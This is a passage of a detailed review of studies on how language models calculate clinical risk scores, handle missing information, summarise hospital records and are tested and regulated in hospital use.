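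The harm is small here, because a nurse can check a baby's muscle tone in seconds. It is greater when the missing finding requires an invasive test, or when treatment has to wait for a result that cannot change the decision. The right balance between the two errors therefore depends on the rule and on how hard the missing finding is to obtain.

The physician also classified the 125 wrong answers that the models gave when told to think step by step. In 102 (82%), the model had assumed plausible values for the missing items, as Gemini 3 Pro did. In another 18, it had abstained or chosen the more serious category because information was missing.

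The 82% is weaker evidence about the cause of the errors than it seems. The published accuracies imply exactly 102 definite answers to undeterminable cases under this prompt, so the two groups may well be the same answers. A model that gives a definite answer to such a case has, in effect, always filled in the missing values. (The paper also gives the total number of answers as 333, but its denominators add up to 666. The overall error rate was therefore 19%, not 38%.)

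### Cautious prompts and self-checks

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature judgements inevitably increases needless abstention. Across all combinations of model and prompt, accuracy on one kind of incomplete case was negatively correlated with accuracy on the other (−0.45).

Their results for individual models look more encouraging. With the cautious prompt instead of the basic one, premature judgements fell from 126 to 82, while errors on determinable cases rose only from 24 to 29. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 got worse on determinable cases, five models stayed the same, and GPT-4o improved slightly. The correlation seems to arise largely because some models abstain more readily than others in both kinds of case.

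For most rules, avoiding 44 premature judgements would justify five more errors of the other kind. But even with the cautious prompt, the models gave a definite answer to more than a third of the undeterminable cases.

Asking the models to check their own answers did not help. In a separate session, each model received the case again with its earlier answer and marked that answer correct or incorrect. o3-pro marked as correct all 32 of its answers to undeterminable cases under the basic prompt, although 21 were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 marked seven of its answers as incorrect, but six of those were correct.

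### Does an unmentioned finding count as absent?

A clinician may reasonably read an unmentioned finding as absent. Doctors don't list every disease a patient doesn't have, and if a note gives a detailed medical history that doesn't mention diabetes, the patient probably isn't diabetic. MedCalc-Bench uses this assumption as an explicit rule for yes/no findings. A model trained on its answer key would learn to treat unmentioned findings as absent, which ClinDet-Bench counts as an error.

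The assumption is more reasonable for some findings than for others. It is much weaker for a blood test, since a missing calcium result usually means that nobody measured it or that the writer left it out. It is also weak when the note has no medical history at all, as in the undeterminable CHADS2 case. Watanabe and colleagues don't report results separately for these situations, and their prompts don't include instructions for unmentioned findings, so some of the errors may reflect a different convention for handling them.

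Hospitals could avoid the ambiguity by having staff record absent findings. But in Heston and Hwang's experiment with the revised Geneva score, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the score less often when the prompt listed absent findings.

A test on insurance claims removes some of the ambiguity. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) gave six models South Korea's official rules on paying for cancer drugs and asked them to classify 222 invented cases as eligible, ineligible or undeterminable. A patient is eligible only if every condition is met, so one violated condition makes the patient ineligible even if other information is missing. The prompt defined all three answers and classed a case as undeterminable if information is missing and no condition is known to be violated.

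The models correctly classified 86% to 99% of the eligible and ineligible cases, but only 45% (GPT-5.4) to 70% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the undeterminable ones. Of the 196 errors on undeterminable cases, 188 were in favour of paying. Adding a prompt to verify each condition step by step made no significant difference.

Some of these errors occur because a model overlooks a condition in the rules and so can't notice that the information for it is missing. Some conditions appear only in a subheading or a footnote of the official document, and most models missed a footnote that limits certain drugs to designated hospitals. Such oversights may help explain why the models got only 17% of the undeterminable cases right for uterine cancer, which had the most complicated rules.

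Seo and colleagues accept that their strict standard suits administrative decisions better than medical ones. If a patient's record mentions no earlier cancer treatment, a doctor may infer that there was none, but an insurance reviewer needs proof.

### A newer test with pairs of cases

ClinDet-Bench has another weakness, which its developers pointed out later in 2026. They created the incomplete cases by removing more and more information, so the undeterminable cases tend to contain the fewest findings. A model could do fairly well by judging how much information a case contains, without working out whether the missing items matter.

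Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, distinguished how much information is missing from whether the risk category can still be determined. In one of their CHADS2 examples, an 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points and is at high risk, although three of the five items are missing. In another, the patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes. Age and previous stroke are the only missing items, so the total could be anything from 1 to 4. Only the first patient's risk category can be determined, even though the second note contains more of the relevant findings.

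The researchers created 120 pairs of cases from 15 scoring rules. Both cases in a pair had the same number of missing items, but only one was determinable, and the model had to pick it. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. The researchers then added one sentence to one of the cases, giving either a relevant finding that didn't change whether the case was determinable or an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as a drug allergy.

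The table shows error rates for three of the five models when the sentence went into the undeterminable case:

| Model | Reasoning | Nothing added | Relevant finding added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 34.2% | 52.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Maximum | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 42.5% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 12.5% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
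| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 34.2% | 49.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0% | 24.2% | 10.8% |

Without extended reasoning, the models did little better than chance, and adding one relevant finding removed most or all of that advantage. Longer text alone can't explain the drop, because adding an irrelevant sentence had the opposite effect. The models evidently took a larger number of relevant findings as a sign that a case was settled, which Watanabe and colleagues call "factor coverage bias."

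In a real consultation, this bias could lead a model to stop asking questions too early when a patient has already given many details, or to keep asking when two facts are enough to decide.

Reasoning helped a great deal. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 got only 2 of the 120 original pairs wrong. ClinDet-Bench's conclusion that this kind of inference is fundamentally difficult for language models is therefore already out of date, at least for short, clear cases. The bias clearly persists in Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, but the added finding increased GPT-5.5's errors from two to six, too few to establish whether it persists in that model.

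The paired format makes the task easier in one respect, because it reveals that exactly one of the two cases is determinable. In a hospital, the model would see one patient at a time and would have to detect missing information without that hint. The researchers didn't test whether GPT-5.5 does that.

### Abstention on exam questions

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark that tests abstention with multiple-choice questions from medical exams. It has four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without key details that GPT-4.1-mini had identified, and one with both changes.

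The researchers measured uncertainty with a method called conformal prediction. It keeps every answer to which the model gives enough probability, and the more answers it keeps, the less certain the model is. In the simpler of two variants, an answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ stays in the set if

$$1 - p(y) \le q$$

The researchers used 30% of the questions to choose $q$ so that the set should contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. If $q$ were 0.8, for example, the set would include every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

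Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty far more than removing key details did. Using larger models, worked examples or chain-of-thought reasoning made little difference to how often models abstained. Machcha and colleagues conclude that developers should give models an explicit way to abstain.

That is sensible advice, but the comparison is uneven. Without an option to abstain, a model can't abstain more often when details are removed. Adding an option can also enlarge the set of plausible answers. And removing an important detail doesn't always make an exam question unanswerable, since the remaining details may still point to one answer. Scoring rules avoid this last problem because the two bounds show exactly when a missing detail matters.

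Two other studies removed the correct option instead of facts about the patient. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) reports that five leading models still chose one of the remaining answers 53% to 82% of the time. In open-ended tests, the models answered inappropriately on 30% of 861 health questions and 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke errors. Safety instructions reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rarely chose an added "I abstain" option, even when the researchers hid the question.

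Some of these answers may only show that the models follow exam conventions, since a student who finds no correct option will usually pick the closest one. This explanation is less convincing for the result with hidden questions. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on questions without a correct option, so these tests can't detect needless abstention.

### Missing evidence in hospital records

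In a long record, a model also has to find out what is missing. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases from real hospital records. The systems had to determine, for example, whether staff had followed a protocol. They could search the record, run calculations and look up official policies before answering yes, no, that data were missing, or that the evidence was medically ambiguous.

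All 16 systems gave firm verdicts in some cases where they should have abstained. An article for the company Scale AI by Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*, reports that they did so in 21% to 55% of the cases that called for abstention, and that they abstained in 7% to 17% of the cases with a definite answer. An ensemble of three AI systems produced the answer key, which matched clinicians' judgement in 91% of a sample of cases with a defined answer.

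One case concerned a patient with liver cirrhosis who had become confused. The systems had to decide whether the record showed a trigger for the confusion and whether staff had checked for the other likely triggers. The patient had stopped taking a medication that prevents such episodes, which is a plausible trigger. But the patient had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection, the most dangerous of the likely triggers, so the correct answer was that data were missing.

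Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer. Seven ruled out infection based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid in the abdomen. If a doctor relied on such an answer while the patient was still in hospital, a treatable infection could go unnoticed.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed accuracy on the hospital records by only 0.7 percentage points, whereas it removed most of the errors on the short paired cases. The short cases contain everything the model needs to identify the missing items. In a hospital record, the system first has to work out which tests the patient should have had and then search for them. Chatrath and colleagues consider finding the evidence the main bottleneck.

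### Calculating the bounds with a program

For a scoring rule, a short program can calculate the lowest and highest possible totals and compare them with the threshold. Watanabe and colleagues used this method to label their pairs. A hospital therefore has little reason to use a language model for this step. Low scores on ClinDet-Bench don't rule out a system in which the model only reads the note.

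The program can be correct only if the model reports missing findings as missing. For the 65-year-old man whose note has no medical history, a model might enter "no" for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and stroke. The program would calculate a total of 0 and classify him as low risk, without any warning. If the model entered "not recorded" instead, the program would calculate a range of possible totals from 0 to 5 and abstain. Each input therefore needs at least three possible values: present, absent and not recorded.

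Such a program could also suggest what to check next. For the patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, it could suggest checking age first. If the patient is 75 or over, the total is at least 2 and the stroke history isn't needed. If the patient is younger, the answer depends only on whether the patient has had a stroke.

A simple program would sometimes abstain needlessly, because it treats every missing item as completely unknown. The experts who reviewed Seo and colleagues' cases found that some drug combinations are only for recurrent or metastatic cancer, so the treatment implies the stage of the disease even if the record doesn't state it. A doctor would infer this immediately, but the program would need a rule for it.

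## Studies on hospital notes and of systems in clinical use

Most of the experiments so far used case reports or text written for a test. Other researchers have run models on real hospital records and compared the results with clinicians' scores. These studies are closer to daily practice, but they need reference scores, and a busy doctor's score may not be accurate enough to use as one.

### Copying a score and inferring one

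If a note already contains a score, as in the annotated discharge summaries of stroke patients, a model only has to find it; otherwise, the model has to infer the score from the findings. A test of inference reveals little if the recorded score is still in the text, because the model can copy it.

Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, had GPT-4 and Llama 2 copy the dates and results of memory and thinking tests from 765 notes, and 22 experts reviewed the answers. A model that copies scores accurately will also copy any that are wrong in the notes.

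*Assessing stroke severity using electronic health record data* (Kogan, Twyman and colleagues, 2020) combined the two tasks for the NIH Stroke Scale. A program extracted recorded totals from physicians' notes for 7,149 patients, and statistical models trained on these patients then estimated totals for patients without a recorded one. Any mistake in the extracted totals carried over into the estimates. Neither this study nor the older system that estimated stroke totals from hospital records shows whether a current language model can read a stroke examination in a hospital note and score its 15 items. The best evidence on inference comes from studies of other rules.

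### Cardiovascular scores from routine letters

*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors' routine scoring at a heart centre in Berlin. For 179 patients who had undergone a procedure for atrial fibrillation, the models read the discharge letter and calculated CHA2DS2-VASc and HAS-BLED, a scoring rule for the risk of bleeding. For the other 76 patients, who had a severely narrowed aortic valve, the models read two discharge letters and three test reports and calculated EuroSCORE II, an equation for the risk of dying after heart surgery.

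Two cardiologists scored every item from the documents without seeing the treating physicians' scores, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers also removed all recorded scores from the text that the models read. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three set-ups:

- **Model alone.** One prompt asked for the complete score, as defined in its original publication.
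- **Retrieval.** The model answered a separate question about each item, with passages from the medical literature to help. A program then calculated the score.
- **Pipeline.** The model again answered a separate question about each item, but with instructions that experts had written. A program then calculated the score.

The table gives averages across the three scores and, for the set-ups that use models, across all six models. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on the risk category. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

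| Source of the score | Alpha | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Retrieval | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Pipeline | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The average typical error mixes points on two scoring rules with percentage points on EuroSCORE II, so it has no simple meaning. Much of the 5.81 comes from EuroSCORE II. For five of the six models, the reported EuroSCORE II result matched what the equation gives for the model's own inputs in at most 15.8% of cases. The CHA2DS2-VASc total matched the model's own item scores more than 97% of the time. As in the SCORE2 study, the models added up points easily, but most could not calculate the equation without a program.

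The models struggled most with deciding which findings earned a point. HAS-BLED gives a point for high blood pressure only if the systolic pressure is above 160 mmHg, while CHA2DS2-VASc counts a diagnosis of high blood pressure even if treatment controls it. Models working alone often gave the HAS-BLED point to patients with well-controlled blood pressure. On CHA2DS2-VASc items, they averaged 91.7% accuracy alone and 97.4% in the pipeline. If errors on the seven items were independent, the models would get every item right for 55% of patients when working alone and 83% in the pipeline.

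Most of the difference came from the experts' instructions. The retrieval set-up used the same kind of program for the final calculation, yet on the two scoring rules it did about as well as the models alone, or worse. A research article defines an item but rarely explains how to recognise it in a discharge letter. The pipeline's prompts included that guidance, such as an instruction to infer diabetes from the latest long-term blood sugar result if the letter didn't mention the diagnosis.

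The comparison with physicians needs more caution. The physicians had recorded a HAS-BLED score for only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, or about 36 people, and their alpha on those scores was −0.06. Without HAS-BLED, their average alpha would be about 0.5 instead of 0.31. The pipeline would probably still score higher, but by less. The cardiologists who set the standard also worked from a form that defined every item, which a doctor on a ward rarely has. Roeschl and colleagues accept that they measured routine documentation, not physicians' best performance.

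The treating physicians may also have known things that the documents left out. Roeschl and colleagues consider this an unlikely explanation, because extra risk factors would have raised the physicians' scores, which were too low on average. That argument doesn't cover physicians who knew that a diagnosis in the letter was outdated or wrong.

Some of the differences could have affected treatment. Among 142 patients with a recorded CHA2DS2-VASc score, the pipeline running on DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 11 who qualified for a blood thinner although their physicians' scores had suggested otherwise. It also found two who may not have needed one, and missed two patients whom the physicians had also missed. However, the study used a cut-off of 2 points for everyone. The 2020 European guidelines firmly recommend treatment from 2 points in men and 3 in women, so the case for treating any woman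 with exactly 2 points was weaker than the study implies.

The experts wrote their instructions at the hospital that supplied the patients. Another hospital, with different documentation habits, would probably have to revise those instructions and retest the pipeline.

### The Charlson index from diagnosis lists

*Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (Borcard, Calek and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on calculating this index of chronic illness from the diagnosis lists of 200 patients at an orthopaedic hospital in Zurich. Doctors had written the lists in German during routine care. Two orthopaedic surgeons and a chiropractor each scored the lists independently, then agreed on one score for each list.

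The models matched the consensus exactly in 34% to 79% of patients. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, can run on a hospital's own computers. Pairs of human raters matched each other more often, in 84% to 89% of patients.

Agreement fell sharply in sicker patients. The researchers had chosen 50 patients from each of four classes of general health, which anaesthetists use before surgery. In the table, R² is 1 for perfect agreement, and a large error lowers it more than a small one:

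| Health class | R² between human raters | GPT-OSS-120B with guidelines: exact match | R² | GPT-5 without guidelines: exact match | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (healthy) | 1.00 | 98% | 0.82 | 98% | 0.82 |
| II | 0.97–0.98 | 92% | 0.92 | 92% | 0.95 |
| III | 0.84–0.93 | 68% | 0.89 | 62% | 0.87 |
| IV (severely ill) | 0.73–0.87 | 56% | 0.76 | 46% | 0.75 |

The 98% in the healthiest class is unimpressive because most of these patients presumably had few or no points to find. The total includes points for age, which the prompt supplied, and 43 of the 50 patients were under 50. A hospital that tested a model mainly on healthy patients would get a flattering result and learn little about how the model performs on the patients for whom the index matters most.

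In the sickest class, both models' R² was still within the range for pairs of human raters, though near the bottom, so these lists are evidently hard for people too.

The three raters then reviewed the cases in which a model disagreed with their consensus. GPT-OSS-120B with guidelines differed from the consensus for 43 patients. The raters decided that the model was right in 11 of these cases and the consensus in 22, and that the other 10 had no definite answer. For GPT-5 without guidelines, they judged the model right in 17 of 51 cases. The consensus was therefore wrong for at least 17 of the 200 patients. The raters knew which score came from the model, and they didn't review cases in which the model and the consensus agreed, although both could have been wrong.

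Depending on the model and prompt, 42% to 58% of the disagreements came from wrong or incomplete knowledge of the index's rules, and 12% to 29% from misreading the list. Arithmetic errors made up at most 10%. In another 22% to 32%, the list was too vague to determine the score, for example because it included kidney failure without the stage or diabetes without any information on complications. Such a patient's score would be better reported as a range of possible totals.

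Borcard and colleagues conclude that record quality limits accuracy more than the models' reasoning does. But they counted more knowledge errors than lists without a definite answer, which is evidence against this conclusion.

Adding the rules to the prompt, which should easily fix knowledge errors, had mixed results. With the raters' written guidelines in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% to 78.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and GPT-5 fell from 74.5% to 69.5%. The Berlin pipeline may have gained more from instructions because its prompts covered one item at a time and a program handled the rest, whereas the Zurich prompt covered the whole index at once.

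### Consciousness, disability and depression

Fernandes and colleagues used regression, rather than a language model, to estimate each day's lowest Glasgow Coma Scale total from that day's notes. Regression gives each word or phrase a fixed weight and combines the weights. There were 2,708 candidate signals, nearly all from the text, and the main version kept 541.

That version sorted days into mild, moderate and severe impairment. It classified 80% of days correctly when the three categories counted equally, and made most of its mistakes around the moderate category. The equal weighting is important because a program that always answered "mild" would have been right on 87% of the test days. When the researchers trained the system on one hospital group and tested it on another, the 80% fell to 72%. A second version estimated the total itself, with a typical error of 2.3 points. The moderate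 band is only four points wide, so an error of that size often changes the category.

Some of the strongest signals were words for breathing tubes and ventilators. Patients on a ventilator are often unconscious, but the scale gives no points for having a tube. The system therefore estimates how patients with similar notes usually score. This may be good enough to compare the severity of illness in large groups, but a doctor treating one patient needs to know how that patient responded.

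Silva, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the Modified Rankin Scale in Electronic Health Records*, used a small language model. The modified Rankin Scale grades disability after a stroke from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), using a single grade rather than a sum of items. The researchers took GatorTron, which its developers had trained partly on clinical notes, and trained it further on 2,290 short passages from the records of 878 patients. Two certified researchers graded each patient and picked the passages that best supported the grade, leaving out any mention of the grade itself.

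The model gave the exact grade for 77% of passages, with a weighted kappa of 0.92. It was right 92% of the time about whether a patient was functionally independent (a grade of 0 to 2). Silva and colleagues compare these results with a review of stroke trials in which human raters agreed on 73% of grades.

That comparison favours the model. A person had already found the relevant passage, which is much of the work in a long record. The researchers also left out cases on which they couldn't agree and notes that were too ambiguous. In the end, they used 75% of the possible passages from hospital discharge and 55% of those from about three months later. The model did worst on grade 2, right next to the cut-off for independence, and got only about a quarter of those passages right. (The abstract gives 28% and the main text 25%.)

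In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models infer a depression severity grade that doctors rarely record. The scale runs from 1 (not ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Three psychiatrists at Johns Hopkins graded 77 notes, and agreement between pairs of them gave weighted kappas of 0.77 to 0.78. GPT-4o, without worked examples, had a kappa of 0.85 with their average grade, and Llama 4 had 0.70.

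GPT-4o agreed with individual psychiatrists about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas from 0.70 to 0.83 across the two prompts tested. Its 0.85 was for agreement with the psychiatrists' average grades, which are steadier than any one person's, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o did better than they did. GPT-4o did worse on notes shorter than about 1,000 words (0.72) than on longer ones (0.92). The psychiatrists and the model read the same text, so the study can't show how well either would match a doctor who had met the patient.

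The researchers had to revise their prompt after a practice round because it didn't make clear that the grade should reflect the patient's current state, and some notes described weeks of depression followed by recent improvement. Scoring rules raise the same problem whenever a record covers more than one day.

### Assistants in everyday use

Some hospitals have built language models into their record systems. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Staff open it inside Epic, the hospital's record software, and ask questions about a patient. The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on the hospital's own server. For each question, it receives the patient's medications, allergies and chronic conditions, along with up to 20 internal documents,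 within a limit of 50,000 characters.

After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations:

| Use | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 36.8% |
| Summaries | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 20.7% |
| Support for clinical decisions | 11.0% |
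| Other, such as translation | 5.0% |

The assistant's own model sorted the conversations into these categories based on each one's title and opening message, so a conversation that began with a lookup and ended in a treatment decision would count as a lookup.

Stanford's hospitals have a similar system called ChatEHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in ChatEHR's first three months. Stanford also runs seven automations, which apply a fixed prompt to many patients' records. The ones the paper discusses in detail look for patients who may be eligible for hospice care, a transfer or a specialist service, or who may have an infection after surgery. Like a scoring rule, they apply criteria to a record, but they don't calculate a published score.

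Neither of these papers describes a hospital that routinely uses a language model as a dedicated scoring tool. But clinicians can ask a general assistant for a score at any time, as some geriatricians in Brussels did. They used the assistant to collect the findings for HEMORR2HAGES, a scoring rule for the risk of bleeding in patients who may need a blood thinner. It found the raw data correctly but misinterpreted several items. One physician wrote a detailed correction but agreed with the overall conclusion that the patient needed the drug and had a high risk of bleeding, so checking the conclusion alone would have missed the mistakes.

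The correction may contain a mistake. The physician wrote that the model should judge the bleeding item by active bleeding, and Griot and colleagues repeat this definition, but the rule as originally published gives the 2 points for a previous bleed. Clinicians can reliably catch scoring errors only with the rule at hand, and a busy clinician may not look it up.

### Errors in summaries of the record

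Most evidence on the accuracy of deployed systems concerns summaries. Errors in summaries matter for scoring rules because a clinician may calculate a score from the summary instead of the full record.

Shah and colleagues used an automated method to check 719 summaries that clinicians had requested from ChatEHR. On average, a summary contained 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such error. In the pilot, a manual review found that the errors mostly concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, and the overall plan of care. An error in timing or in a laboratory value can change a score.

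Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports a higher error rate from an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. They studied a summary tool in Epic at a group of seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. The detector had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of facts in a validation set, but that set contained only five summaries. If the detector also misjudged about 3% of facts in the 671 summaries, the true rate could be between about 9% and 15%.

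The article calls the flagged facts fabricated, which may be too strong. The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's notes, and the article doesn't specify whether the detector compared the facts with those notes or with the whole record. Using so few notes is also a problem because a scoring rule may depend on one line in a skipped note, although many notes in a record repeat each other. When staff generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time, so the findings available for a score could change between versions.

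Tools with access to more of the record can also miss information. In a pilot where a model drafted hospital summaries overnight, the most common problem physicians reported was missing information (25%), ahead of factual mistakes (20%) and invented content (2%), according to epocrates. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the draft was written, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. Several scoring rules depend on such results.

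*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 responses from a system for primary care in Africa and found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of them (3.4%). In one, the system wrote that the patient had no signs of dehydration, although the note didn't mention hydration. The experiments on missing information found the same kind of error. In another response, the system flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Either mistake could change a score.

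### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to check what a model writes, but very few clinicians report what they find. In the Brussels pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 responses (5.8%), and after the hospital-wide launch, users rated fewer than 1%. At Stanford, about 5% of users give feedback. A low number of reported errors is therefore very weak evidence that such a system is accurate.

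The ratings are also hard to interpret. One physician in Brussels rated an answer positively while noting that it omitted the exact measurements of an eye operation. The only hallucination reported in the pilot was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care, which no note mentioned but which the physician said was true.

NYU Langone Health in New York piloted a summary tool on 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the text in the model's summaries than in those by physicians. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as a model's draft. The residents may have changed less and missed errors because the model's drafts read well. This tendency to trust polished output is called automation bias.

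Yesil Science describes a survey in which 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. The article treats this as a sign of distrust, but given the error rate in the same study, it seems more worrying that almost half would check so little.

None of this measures how often clinicians catch a wrong score. Researchers could test this by showing clinicians model-generated scores, some with deliberate errors, and counting how many errors they correct. Displaying each item next to the sentence it came from would probably help clinicians catch errors, since they could check the evidence without searching the record. The Brussels assistant lists the documents it consulted and links to many of them, but the reader still has to find the right line.

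### Medical device rules

Software that calculates or interprets a clinical score can count as a medical device, which gives its maker legal duties. EU law allows a hospital to build a device for its own use if it meets requirements for safety, performance and quality management. The Brussels hospital notified Belgium's medicines agency of its assistant under this provision. Griot and colleagues place the assistant in class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. Software belongs in a higher class if the decisions it informs could lead to serious harm or death, which could well apply to a score that guides emergency stroke treatment.

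The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, adds requirements for high-risk systems. To prepare for them, the Brussels team documented the assistant's intended use and known limits, tracked every version of the model, trained users and set up monitoring.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must be for health professionals and must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. A tool that shows the points for each item and the supporting text has a much better claim to the exemption than one that shows only a total. The exemption depends on whether staff can check the recommendations, so a hospital still has to find out whether they actually do.

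### Testing before and after adoption

A hospital can start with a retrospective test, in which a model scores old records and clinicians work out the correct scores independently. The Berlin and Zurich studies did this. Such a test is fairly cheap, puts no patient at risk, and shows which items the model gets wrong. The hospital can repeat it with a new prompt or model.

The sample needs to be large enough to reveal rare errors and to include enough patients near the threshold. If a model puts none of $n$ patients in the wrong category, the true error rate could still be as high as about

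$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. After 100 patients without an error, the rate could be 3%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

Old records can also contain more information than they did when the decision was made. The Berlin models were given discharge letters, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. An emergency doctor who needs a score within minutes may have only a few lines of text and no laboratory results.

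A silent trial deals with this problem by running the model on current patients' records without showing staff its output. The hospital can then find out whether the necessary notes exist in time, whether the software retrieves them, and how often the model has to abstain. Staff continue to score patients without the model's influence, so their scores remain a fair comparison. A silent trial could expose faults like the missing laboratory results in the overnight drafts before anyone relied on the output.

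Researchers at a Dutch hospital also tested a tool before its launch, though they compared finished documents. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers 292 pairs of summaries. Reviewers found no significant difference in correctness, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. Neither this design nor a silent trial can show how clinicians will behave once the tool is part of their work, such as whether they will ignore good advice or accept bad advice.

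Only live monitoring can show whether a system keeps working after deployment. At Stanford, staff keep a test set with correct answers for each automation and rerun it whenever the underlying model changes. They also periodically re-extract data for some of the same patients, which can reveal that a change elsewhere in the record system has cut off part of the input. Both checks would work equally well for a scoring tool.

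Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice automation's suggestions on which they gave feedback, but they were judging patients whom the automation had flagged. The figure therefore doesn't account for patients it wrongly passed over. Feedback on a scoring rule would likewise miss patients whose totals were too low and who therefore never got a second look. To find them, a hospital would have to review a random sample of all scores, including the low ones.

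Live use also makes comparisons with clinicians' own scores unreliable. When doctors see the model's total before recording their own, some will copy it, and agreement will rise even if accuracy doesn't. The reviewers of the random sample should therefore score the notes without seeing the model's answer.

Even accurate scores may not improve care, and no controlled study has tested whether either hospital system does. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure patients' outcomes or time savings. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR saves about $2.2 million a year in physicians' time, but they assume that each question saves 10 minutes. A hospital could test whether a scoring tool helps patients by introducing it on some wards before others and comparing how often patients in each group receive the right treatment.
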